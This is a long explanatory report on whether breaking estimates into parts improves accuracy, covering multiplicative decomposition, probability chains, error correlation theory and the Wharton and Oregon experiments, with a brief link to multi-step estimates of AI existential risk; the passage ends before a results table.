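# Does Breaking an Estimate into Parts Make It More Accurate? The Record of Judgmental Decomposition and Its Bearing on AI Risk Chains

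## What decomposition is and how its accuracy is scored

Judgmental decomposition is a method of estimating a quantity or probability that people find hard to judge. The estimator splits it into parts, judges each part, and combines the answers by arithmetic. Since the 1970s, psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied when the result is more accurate than a single judgment of the whole. Their findings bear on several well-known estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (the risk that AI brings about human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). These estimates multiply a series of judged probabilities, and no one can yet compare the product with an outcome.

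In a typical problem from *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), business students estimated how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Some answered directly. Others answered six smaller questions: how many people lived in the United States, how large the average family was, what percentage of families owned a camera, what percentage of those owned a Polaroid, how many packs an owner used in the year, and what percentage of the film was colour. According to Polaroid's annual reports, the answer was 51 million packs.

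Suppose someone wants to estimate how many packs of colour Polaroid film a country uses. They guess that it has 200 million people, with four to a family, that 70% of families have a camera and 20% of those have a Polaroid, that each Polaroid owner uses six packs, and that 70% of packs are colour. (These guesses are invented.) That makes 50 million families, 35 million with a camera, 7 million with a Polaroid, 42 million packs and 29.4 million colour packs. The 29.4 million is a *decomposed estimate*. A single guess at the number of colour packs, say 5 million, is a *direct estimate*, which much of the literature calls global or holistic. Most people know roughly how large a family is, but almost nobody has a feel for national film consumption, so one might expect the decomposed estimate to be more accurate.

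### Raiffa's rationale

The classic argument for decomposition comes from Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis. This discipline helps people choose under uncertainty by writing down their options and the probability and value of each possible outcome. "The spirit of decision analysis is to divide and conquer", Raiffa wrote in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, in a passage that Armstrong and colleagues quote. The analyst breaks a complex problem into simpler ones, thinks clearly about each, and uses logic to combine the results.

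Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field, described the practical need for decomposition. A business decision might depend on several uncertainties, some a matter for production managers and others for marketing or financial specialists, with no prospect of collecting sample data on any of them. Splitting the problem lets each person judge the part they know. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, give a more psychological reason. They argue that decomposition spares experts the modelling they would have to do in their heads to answer directly. Armstrong and colleagues also expected errors in the parts to offset one another, though they may not.

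Raiffa knew that the inputs were poor. Around 1960 he and his Harvard colleague Robert Schlaifer collected probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. They learned to ask for the same judgment in two ways and to confront the expert with any inconsistency. When critics objected to building a logical structure on such inputs, the statistician Jimmy Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." That is a reason to use judgment rather than none, but it doesn't show whether judging the parts is more accurate than judging the whole. In 1975 Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence on that question beyond a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which decomposition gave better predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live.

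### Four operations

People use "decomposition" for at least four calculations. All four are exact identities, so true values for the parts give the true value of the target. They differ in what the estimator has to judge and in how adding another part affects the total.

**Multiplicative decomposition** splits a target quantity into factors. The high-school dropout problem from the same 1975 experiment works like this (the inputs are again invented):

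```
target = factor 1 × factor 2 × ... × factor n

200 million people × 30% in school × 25% of those in high school × 10% dropping out
= 1.5 million dropouts   (true figure for 1969: 2.69 million)
```

Multiplying by another factor raises the total if the factor is greater than 1 and lowers it if the factor is less than 1. Dividing by a number, such as family size in the film problem, counts as multiplying by a fraction.

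**Segmentation** splits the target into pieces and adds them:

```
target = segment 1 + segment 2 + ... + segment n

0.9 billion lb of tobacco for cigarettes + 0.2 billion for other uses + 0.4 billion exported
= 1.5 billion lb   (true US production in 1969: 1.8 billion)
```

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) use "decomposition" only when the parts of an estimate are multiplied. When the parts are added, they call it segmentation or disaggregation. Many real problems mix the two. Students who estimated tobacco production in parts, for example, had to calculate the amounts for cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco separately by multiplication before the amounts could be added. The risk specific to segmentation is forgetting a segment, which makes the total too low.

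**Conditioned assessment** applies to a probability. The estimator picks a set of conditions of which exactly one must hold, judges the event's probability under each, and averages these figures, weighting each by the probability of its condition. This is the law of total probability:

```
P(A) = P(A | C1) × P(C1) + P(A | C2) × P(C2) + ... + P(A | Cn) × P(Cn)

Harvest fails with probability 0.40 in a drought and 0.05 otherwise; drought has probability 0.20
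P(failure) = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.12
```

The vertical bar means "given". The term comes from Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. The same averaging works for quantities. If a firm expects to sell 50,000 units in a recession and 80,000 otherwise, and puts the chance of recession at 0.3, its overall expectation is 71,000. Because the result is an average, it always lies between the lowest and highest conditional figures, however many conditions the estimator adds. Andradottir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, analysed how many such conditions a forecaster should use.

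**A probability chain** multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each judged on the supposition that all the earlier steps have occurred. This is the chain rule:

```
P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × ... × P(An | A1 and ... and An-1)

A bill leaves committee (0.5), then passes the lower house (0.8), then passes the upper house (0.6)
P(bill passes) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24
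```

Each step's probability must be estimated on the supposition that the earlier steps have happened. Before the committee has voted, the bill has only a 0.4 chance of passing the lower house and a 0.24 chance of passing the upper house. An estimator who multiplied these unconditional figures would get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.048, a fifth of the correct answer. Adding a step can never raise the product, because no probability exceeds 1. The product is the probability of the target only if the target requires every step. If the law could also come into force by decree, the chain would omit that route and 0.24 would be too low.

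Estimates of existential risk from AI that multiply the probabilities of successive stages, such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, are probability chains. They are easy to confuse with multiplicative decomposition because both multiply a series of numbers, and the two do overlap. In the film problem, the figures that 70% of families own a camera and 20% of camera-owning families own a Polaroid form a short chain about a randomly chosen family. A survey could check both percentages, but no survey can supply frequencies for the steps of an AI chain, because they describe a single course of events that has not yet happened.

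People also commonly confuse multiplying factors with conditioned assessment. Gomez and colleagues equate averaging over conditions with "Fermitisation", Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's term for a habit of very good forecasters. The term is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but what most people call a Fermi estimate is a product of rough factors, as in the film problem. Evidence that averaging over conditions helps therefore does not show that multiplying a chain helps, and we need to sort the experiments by operation before drawing lessons from them.

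### Measures of accuracy for quantities

Armstrong and colleagues scored each estimate by its *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten. They used a ratio because quantities such as film packs and bushels of wheat differ too much in size for plain differences between estimate and truth to be comparable. For the film problem, the decomposed estimate of 29.4 million has an error ratio of 51 ÷ 29.4, or 1.7, and the direct guess of 5 million has one of 10.2. An estimate that is too high by a given factor scores the same as one that is too low by that factor.

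For the same reason, the error ratio doesn't show whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. The *log error*, the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, does. In base 10 it is −0.24 for the estimate of 29.4 million and −1.01 for the guess of 5 million, with the minus sign marking an underestimate. When factors are multiplied, their log errors add. If one factor is estimated at twice its true value and another at half its true value, their log errors are +0.30 and −0.30, which sum to zero, just as the errors cancel in the product. The theory of how errors in the parts combine depends on this property.

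MacGregor and Armstrong summarised people's error ratios with the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n values. A wild guess affects it less than it affects an ordinary average. For example, error ratios of 2 and 50 have an ordinary average of 26 but a geometric mean of 10.

Averaging estimates before scoring them can give a very different result from scoring each one and then averaging. If the true figure is 51 million packs and two people guess 5.1 million and 510 million, each is wrong by a factor of ten, so the geometric mean of their error ratios is 10. But the geometric mean of their *estimates* is 51 million, which gives the pair a perfect error ratio of 1. MacGregor and Armstrong scored group estimates when they reanalysed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, but scored individuals when they reanalysed the 1975 one. The two sets of figures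 are not directly comparable, because one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate only in the group scores.

A second mistake is to compare error ratios by subtraction. Falls from 20 to 10 and from 11 to 1 are both differences of ten, but the first is a twofold gain and the second is elevenfold. MacGregor and Armstrong made this mistake in their own experiment. For six problems with very large answers, they subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one, found a median difference of 19.78, and called it "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". Division gives a much smaller typical gain. For athletic shoes, the error ratio fell from 19.95 to 15.85, a 1.3-fold gain. Across the six problems, the quotients range from 0.7, where decomposition did harm, to 50, with a median of about 4. A fourfold gain is still worth having, but anyone who applies the figure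 of twenty to another subject is using a number that the data do not support.

### Measures of accuracy for probabilities

The error ratio usually can't be computed for a probability, because it needs a true value and we can observe only whether the event happens. Researchers instead use a *quadratic score*, as Kleinmuntz and colleagues did when they compared conditioned and direct assessments of 32 general-knowledge questions. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

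The quadratic score barely penalizes errors among small probabilities, however. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected extra penalty is (p − q)². Saying 0.6 when the true chance is 0.5 adds 0.01 on average. Saying 0.001 when the true chance is 0.01, a tenfold error, adds 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much. So a method can score well on ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about rare disasters, where a factor of ten may change what a government ought to do.

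*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a person is calibrated, 60% of the statements to which they give a probability of 0.6 turn out to be true. Raiffa and his colleagues asked experts for interquartile ranges, which should contain the true value half the time. The experts were overconfident, and their ranges contained it only about a third of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, since someone who gives the same long-run chance of rain every day will be calibrated but won't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration also takes many judgments to measure, because an event that can happen only once yields a single score and no frequency.

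### Three conditions for success

MacGregor and Armstrong did not expect decomposition to help everywhere. They named three conditions that a problem should meet:

1. The target is difficult to estimate directly.
2. The errors in the parts are smaller, relatively speaking, than the error in a direct estimate of the target.
3. The errors in the parts do not have strong positive correlations with one another. In other words, they do not tend to lie in the same direction.

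The first condition is needed because someone who already knows that the Earth is about 93 million miles from the sun gains nothing by working the distance out from parts. The other two conditions depend on each other. Suppose a direct estimate is wrong by a factor of four, and each of three factors is wrong by only a factor of two. Every part is then easier to estimate than the whole, but if all three errors are on the high side, the product is too high by a factor of eight, double the error of the direct estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong preferred negatively correlated errors, which offset one another. MacGregor's later review chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, identifies correlated errors as a particular danger for multiplication and recommends decomposing only when people can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target.

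Whether people can estimate the parts more confidently than the whole is a weaker test than whether they can estimate them more accurately, but it is often the only test available. An experimenter can measure the error in every part by checking an almanac, while a forecaster has to rely on how sure people feel or how widely their answers vary. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledged that their conditions are hard to state in operational terms. The rest of this report uses theory, experiments and field records to examine how far the conditions hold and whether an estimator can tell in advance that they do.

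## Theory of how errors in the parts combine

MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions require the errors in the parts to be small and not strongly correlated. Simple algebra shows how small the errors have to be and how quickly the advantage of decomposing disappears as they become more correlated.

### Random error in a product

When a target is the product of n factors, its log error is the sum of the factors' log errors. A factor's *spread* is the standard deviation of its log errors across the people who estimate it. In base-10 logarithms, a spread of 0.3 means that people are typically wrong by about a factor of two, and a spread of 1.0 means a factor of ten.

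The variance of a sum (variance is the square of the spread) equals the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. To keep things simple, give every factor the same spread s and every pair of errors the same correlation r. There are then n variances of s² and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with a covariance of r·s²:

```
variance of the product's log error = n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²
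                                    = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)
```

Direct estimates with a spread of 1.0 are typically wrong by a factor of 10. Suppose the target is split into five factors with a spread of 0.3 each. If their errors are independent, r is 0, the variance is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, and the spread is the square root, 0.67. The typical error is then a factor of 4.7, about half that of the direct estimates. If r is 0.5, the variance triples to 1.35 and the spread is 1.16. The typical error is then a factor of 14.5, which is worse than estimating the target directly.

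The five factors are equally easy to estimate in both cases. Each estimate is off by a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten for the direct estimate of the target. A correlation of 0.31 between the factors' errors is enough to eliminate the gain from decomposing. With independent errors, five factors beat this direct estimate if each has a spread below 0.45. The limit falls to 0.26 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.20 at a correlation of 1. Knowing that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole is therefore not enough to decide whether to decompose.

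Negative correlations between the errors would help, but the average correlation can't be very negative when there are many parts. The lowest possible average is −1 for two errors and −0.25 for five.

Decomposition failed on one of MacGregor and Armstrong's problems, and the failure can be explained without assuming correlated errors. They asked people how many Argentines immigrated to the United States each year (the answer was 2,800) and measured the interquartile range of the estimates. For direct estimates it was 1.00 in base-10 logs, so the upper quartile was ten times the lower. The estimates of each part had just as wide a range. By the formula, multiplying several such parts must widen the range unless their errors offset one another, and the decomposed estimates had a range of 2.14, or a factor of about 140. MacGregor and Armstrong added that the errors were not independent.

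The formula leaves out how far the estimates as a group are from the truth, as their question about car accidents shows. The true figure was 24.1 million a year. The quartiles of the direct estimates were 100,000 and 1.5 million, and those of the decomposed estimates were 1.2 million and 63 million. Decomposition spread the estimates out more, which counts as a failure if spread is the only measure. But most of the direct estimates were far too low, while the range of the middle half of the decomposed estimates included the true figure.

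### Bias that repeats at every step

An error that nearly everyone makes is a *bias*. It doesn't show up in the spread, because spread measures only how far people differ from one another. If people overestimate every factor by the same average log error b, the bias in the product is n·b, and the expected squared error has two terms:

```
mean squared log error = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r) + (n·b)²
```

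A bias of 0.1 in log10 units makes each factor about 26% too high. Over five factors, the bias adds up to 0.5, which makes the product too high by a factor of 3.2. MacGregor's chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends collecting several estimates and combining them. This shrinks the random term if people's errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce the bias, however many people take part. MacGregor also suggests decomposing the same target in several ways and reconciling the results, which offers some protection because a different set of parts may not share the bias.

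Errors compound the same way in probability chains. If a target requires six steps and each has a probability of 0.95, given the steps before it, the product is 0.74. An estimator who puts each step at 0.85 gets 0.38. The difference between 0.85 and 0.95 would seem small on a single step, but over six steps it cuts the answer by about half.

Some experiments on probability judgment have measured a pull toward 0.5, which would make the estimate for a chain of likely steps too low and the estimate for a chain of unlikely steps too high. The same absolute error matters more when the steps are unlikely, because multiplication carries through relative errors. An error of 0.1 doubles a probability of 0.1 but changes a probability of 0.95 by only about a tenth. If six steps each have a true probability of 0.1 and the estimator gives 0.2 for each, the product is 64 times too large.

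Likely steps also leave more room to understate a probability than to overstate it. An estimator can't overstate a probability of 0.95 by more than about 5%. With six such steps, the product can be at most about 1.36 times the correct value, but it can be too low by any factor. This asymmetry is part of what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Estimates from long chains aren't always too low, though, because a chain can also contain unlikely steps that the estimator overstates.

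### Dependent events and correlated errors

People often say that the steps of a chain "are correlated", which can mean two things. The events may depend on one another, so that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Or the estimator's *errors* may be correlated, so that someone who is too pessimistic about one step is too pessimistic about the next. Correct conditional probabilities fully account for dependence between events but do not address correlation between errors.

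Suppose a company needs six permits from a government that it thinks is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A friendly government grants each permit with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.3. The decisions are independent once we know which kind of government it is. Before we know, the probability of getting any one permit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Multiplying the six probabilities together gives 0.047.

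The right answer is 0.266, nearly six times as high:

```
P(all six) = 0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.3^6
           = 0.5 × 0.5314 + 0.5 × 0.0007
           = 0.266
```

Almost all of it comes from the friendly government, which grants all six permits more than half the time. The chain rule gives the same figure, provided that the company revises its opinion of the government after each supposed success:

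| Permit | Probability that the government is friendly, given the earlier permits | Probability of this permit, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.296 |
| 6 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.266 |

The revisions need to be large. The company should go from 50% sure that the government is friendly to 90% sure by the third permit. If it raises each probability only half as far above 0.6 as it should, the product is 0.12, which is better than 0.047 but still less than half the right answer.

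Dependence can also make the product too high. If a firm has a 0.5 chance of winning each of two contracts but can win only one, multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives a 0.25 chance of winning both, when the true chance is zero.

Now suppose the company accounts perfectly for the dependence between permits but believes that a friendly government grants each one with probability 0.8, when the true figure is 0.9. Its conditional probabilities are 0.55, 0.66, 0.74, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.80. That one wrong belief makes all six too low, and their product is 0.13, half of what it should be.

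Errors in the estimates can be correlated even when the events are unrelated. An engineer who is optimistic by temperament may overrate the reliability of six unrelated machines, making the errors in the estimates strongly correlated even though the machines fail independently. So a defender of a probability chain who replies that "every step is conditional on the earlier ones" has answered the objection about dependent events but not the one about correlated errors.

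### Errors in an average

Much of the formal theory of decomposed probabilities concerns conditioned assessment, which averages over conditions instead of multiplying steps. The main model, from *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988), treats each stated probability as a psychological measurement made up of a true score and a random error. A person's true score is roughly the average answer they would give if they could make the same judgment afresh many times. It need not match the event's real probability, so the model covers the consistency of judgments but not their bias.

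Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, sets out the assumptions. Errors in the conditional probabilities may correlate with one another, and so may errors in the probabilities of the conditions, but the model assumes that errors of one type are unrelated to errors of the other. For two conditions with probabilities w and 1 − w, the result is approximately:

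```
variance = w²·t1² + (1 − w)²·t2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·t1·t2 + (p1 − p2)²·v²

p1, p2 = the event's probability under each condition
t1, t2 = the typical random error in judging p1 and p2
r      = the correlation between those two errors
v      = the typical random error in judging w
```

For example, a project might have a 0.7 probability of finishing on time if its funding arrives early and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the probability of early funding is 0.5, the decomposed estimate is 0.55. We assume that every judgment, including a direct one, has a typical random error of 0.10. If the errors in the two conditional probabilities are independent, the decomposed estimate has an error of about 0.077, which is 23% less than the direct one. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.092, and with a correlation of 1 it is 0.104.

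So the average improves on the direct estimate even though its parts are no easier to judge, and at worst it is slightly less accurate. Multiplying can increase the error much more. The product of five factors with perfectly correlated errors has five times the spread of one factor. This is because a product counts every factor's relative error in full, while an average weights each error by its condition's probability, and those probabilities add up to 1.

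Ravinder and colleagues used the percentage change in random error to compare decomposed with direct assessment. According to Cho, they concluded that decomposition could reduce this error considerably, particularly when people can judge the components more precisely than the target, and that adding components reduces error only up to a point. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* later found gains in both accuracy and consistency, though on general-knowledge questions.

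Averaging loses much of this advantage when the target is a rare event that happens almost only under one condition. Suppose that a dam fails with probability 0.1 in an extreme flood and 0.00001 otherwise, and that the probability of such a flood is 0.01. The overall probability of failure is about 0.00101, and 99% of it comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.01. If the estimator doubles both of those numbers, the result is about four times the correct value, as it would be in a two-step chain, because the other condition contributes too little to offset the error.

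Adding segments is closer to averaging than to multiplying. Cho describes a 1985 analysis by Armstrong, which found that segmentation helps when the segments are fairly independent and similar in importance, and the information about each is sound. If two segments of 50 units each have independent errors of 20%, the total of 100 has an error of 14%. If the segments are 90 and 10, the error is 18%, because the smaller segment's error can offset little of the larger one's.

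Cho's own work concerned choices between options such as jobs, which people can judge by scoring pay, location and other attributes and taking a weighted average of the scores. He showed algebraically that the random variation in the overall score usually falls as the number of attributes rises, though each further split reduces it by less. He then asked people to evaluate six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall judgment to twelve specific attributes, and to repeat the exercise two weeks later. The more attributes they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, again with diminishing gains.

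However, the correlation between the two sessions' scores did not differ significantly across the levels of detail. Cho concluded that decomposition may steady the score of each option without making people rank the options more consistently. This may be because averaging over many attributes pulls the options' scores closer together, so smaller fluctuations can still change their order. The experiment couldn't test accuracy, since there is no correct answer to how much someone should like a job.

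### The best number of parts

Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, examined how finely an estimator should split a quantity into factors. They wrote that practitioners had until then largely left the level of detail to judgment. They argued that there is an optimum level, that both the level of detail and the way of recombining the parts can change the answer significantly, and that poor choices can produce large inaccuracies.

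Cho explains their distinction between two sources of error. *Parameter errors* are mistakes in the numbers people supply. *Modelling errors* are mistakes in the structure, such as leaving out an important component, combining components by the wrong formula or ignoring dependence between them. The permit example contains only a modelling error. Every input of 0.6 was correct, but the company got 0.047 instead of 0.266.

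Parameter errors alone can produce an optimal number of factors. This can happen if finer splitting makes each factor easier to judge but never removes all the error. In the hypothetical example below, each factor has a spread of 0.125 + 0.875/n, where n is the number of factors. The direct estimate is the case n = 1, with a spread of 1.0.

| Number of factors | Spread of each factor | Spread of the product, independent errors | Spread of the product, correlation 0.5 |
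|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

When errors are independent, the best number of factors is seven, though anything from five to twelve does about as well. When the correlation between errors is 0.5, the best number is two, which is barely better than a direct guess, and splitting the problem into twelve factors is much worse than not splitting it at all. The right amount of detail depends on this correlation, the quantity an estimator working alone is least able to observe.

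For conditioned assessment, the equivalent question is how many conditions to use. Earlier analyses assumed that adding conditions changes neither how informative the conditions are nor how precisely people can judge the conditional averages and the conditions' probabilities. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* rejects this assumption as unreasonable and in some cases mathematically impossible. The conditions' probabilities, for example, must sum to 1, so each becomes smaller on average as conditions are added, and the typical error in each can't stay the same size indefinitely.

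Andradóttir and Bier replaced the constants with models of how each quantity might change, and focused on small numbers of conditions, which are the most likely in practice. Depending on the model, decomposition was never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of conditions. Earlier work had not found the case in which it is always worthwhile. So there is no general rule such as "use three conditions". Whether and how far to decompose depends on how people's precision changes as they split the problem, and that can't be determined from theory.

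Experiments reviewed by Cho suggest that splitting a problem can change people's judgments in ways that none of these variance formulas capture. In a 1983 study by Weber, people weighted the attributes that mattered to them in a car. When the list replaced cost per mile with depreciation and yearly operating costs, those two items together received significantly more weight than cost per mile had alone. A 1988 study by Weber and colleagues found the same effect with more elaborate lists. Whoever decides which parts of a problem to spell out may therefore influence the answer, even if the judgments contain no random error.

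The estimator's choice of conditions also matters. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradòttir and Bier, 1998) models how this choice affects both the average value of the target under each condition and the uncertainty that remains within each. The results resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups and samples each one separately. Stratified sampling works best when the groups differ greatly from one another and the members of each group are alike. By the same logic, a forecaster should look for a condition that settles most of the uncertainty about the target.

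That advice holds when people can judge the conditions' probabilities reasonably precisely. The formula for two conditions shows why. Return to the project with a 0.55 chance of finishing on time, and compare the mild condition (0.7 against 0.4) with a more decisive one that makes the probability 0.95 or 0.15. Suppose that the decisive condition also makes the conditional judgments easier, so that their typical error falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The typical error of the final estimate is then:

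| | Condition's probability judged with an error of 0.10 | Condition's probability judged with an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild condition | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| Decisive condition | 0.087 | 0.039 |

A decisive condition settles nearly everything about the target, so uncertainty about the target becomes uncertainty about how likely the condition is. It is therefore a much better choice than a less decisive condition if the forecaster knows that probability, and a worse one otherwise.

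## Experiments on large unknown quantities

Researchers have had to measure how precisely people judge the parts and how far their errors offset one another, because neither can be derived from theory. In most experiments, they choose a quantity listed in an almanac, ask some people to estimate it directly and others to estimate its parts, and compare the error ratios.

### Five problems at Wharton

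In 1975 Armstrong and colleagues tested 151 students at the Wharton School in three groups of about 50. In each class, a random half of the students got the direct questions and the rest got the decomposed ones. All three groups worked on the dropout, film and tobacco problems. Groups 2 and 3 also estimated how many families there were in the United States and how many postcards a Philadelphia radio station received in a contest. The station had promised a free rock concert to the high school that sent in the most cards with "Carefree Sugarless Gum" handwritten on them, and 66.5 million cards arrived.

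The researchers expected families to be the easiest problem and the contest the hardest, and six other students ranked the five problems in the same order. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the decomposed questions without knowing the answers. They looked for parts that people would know something about and that mattered about equally to the result. They also relied heavily on percentages, which keep answers between 0 and 100.

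The table gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, followed by the one for decomposed estimates.

| Problem | True answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 57 million | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 1.8 billion lb | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
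| Contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one (dropouts in group 3). It was especially good at preventing very large errors. Of the direct estimates for tobacco, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The median gain is 1.9-fold when each direct figure is divided by its decomposed counterpart, but for tobacco the gain was 49-fold in group 1, 2.4-fold in group 2 and 1.6-fold in group 3. Most of this variation comes from the direct estimates, whose median error ratio was 103 in group 1 and 9 in group 3. Each median comes from about 25 people, so some of the difference is probably chance. But the researchers also told group 3 to use the full 15 minutes, reworded the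 questions and reversed their order. Direct estimates may improve when people think for longer. Cash prizes, which only group 2 could win, made no apparent difference.

Armstrong and colleagues also predicted that decomposition would help most where people knew least. They tested this by ranking the problems by the difference between the two error ratios, which favours problems with large errors. In group 3, the difference was 166 for the contest problem and 2.4 for the film problem, yet the error ratio fell by a factor of 1.9 in both. If we rank the problems by the quotient of the two ratios instead, the correlation with difficulty is 0.9 in group 2 and 0.8 in group 3. With only five problems, a rank correlation has to reach 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level, even on a one-tailed test. The prediction still looks plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared.

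The contest estimates were very inaccurate with or without decomposition. Even with it, the typical student was wrong by a factor of 148 in one group and 185 in the other. The students had to estimate the population of greater Philadelphia, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. For example, invented guesses of 5 million people, 7% in high school, 20% taking part and ten cards each give 700,000 cards, which is too low by a factor of 95. To reach the true total, each of those 70,000 participants would have had to write 950 cards. Estimating the number of participants doesn't help someone who has no idea how many cards each would write for a free concert.

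### Who designs the breakdown

In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (1988), MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people 16 questions about quantities such as the number of people who work in American hospitals, and varied how much help each group received. One group got a complete algorithm, with a list of parts to estimate and instructions for combining them. A second group estimated the same parts, then judged the total without being told how to combine them. A third group listed the factors they thought relevant and estimated each one before judging the total. A fourth listed factors but didn't estimate them, and a fifth had no help.

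Estimates generally became more accurate, and people agreed with one another more, as the help became more structured. But the experimenters had written the algorithms themselves. They acknowledged that this limits how far the results apply in practice, where the estimator has to work out the structure as well as the numbers.

There is a little evidence on how well people decompose problems themselves. In 1975 Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people break down two problems themselves and gave 11 others a ready-made breakdown. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, though the differences weren't significant in so small a sample. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to build algorithms for checking an answer that someone else had given them. People could learn to build complete and useful algorithms, but false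 beliefs about the facts that went into them seriously biased the results.

### The extreme-and-uncertain rule

By the early 1990s decomposition had a reputation as a useful, low-risk method. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that it helped only with quantities that were both *extreme* (very large) and *uncertain* (not already known to the people estimating them). They reasoned that people lack intuition for very large numbers and guess smaller ones that seem more reasonable, and that decomposition lets them work with numbers they can grasp.

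A misprint in the 1975 paper illustrates how poorly people handle large numbers. The paper gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, more than 300 for every person in the country. The authors missed the error in proofreading, and other papers cited the figure without questioning it.

MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed the 1988 data. They picked six problems that had answers of more than seven digits and drew widely different estimates: the value of imported cars, spending on alcohol, the amounts of mail, petrol and cigarettes, and the number of welfare cases. For comparison, they picked five with smaller answers on which people largely agreed, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages. For each problem, they compared the geometric mean of the group's estimates with the true answer.

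| Source | Problems | Direct | Decomposed | Gain (direct ÷ decomposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, extreme and uncertain | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 1988, neither | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1975, extreme and uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 1975, not extreme | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The contrast in the 1988 data is striking, but the 33-fold gain is for group estimates. The 1975 figures, which score individuals, show a gain about a tenth as large. MacGregor and Armstrong nevertheless averaged the two sets and reported that decomposition "reduced error by a ratio of 68.3" on the nine extreme problems. That figure is a weighted average of two differences between the direct and decomposed error ratios, 96.3 and 12.3, rather than a ratio. Using subtraction also led them to exaggerate the harm on ordinary problems. They said that decomposition raised the error by 50%, but the error ratio rose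 from 1.8 to 2.3, an increase of 28%.

The reanalysis also could not separate the effect of size from that of uncertainty. Across the 16 problems from 1988, the number of digits in the answer correlated at about 0.75 with the spread of the estimates. The reanalysis compared problems that were both extreme and uncertain with problems that were neither. It left out the five that were only one or the other, which might have shown which property matters. The families problem from 1975 suggests that a large answer is not enough for decomposition to help. Its answer was 57 million, but most people could work it out, and decomposing it improved accuracy almost not at all.

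### The 1994 experiment

For a new test, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed questions. Four of the ten problems had answers of at most four digits, and six had answers of at least seven. The error ratios below are geometric means across individuals. A gain below 1 means that decomposition made the estimates worse, and an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 0.001 level.

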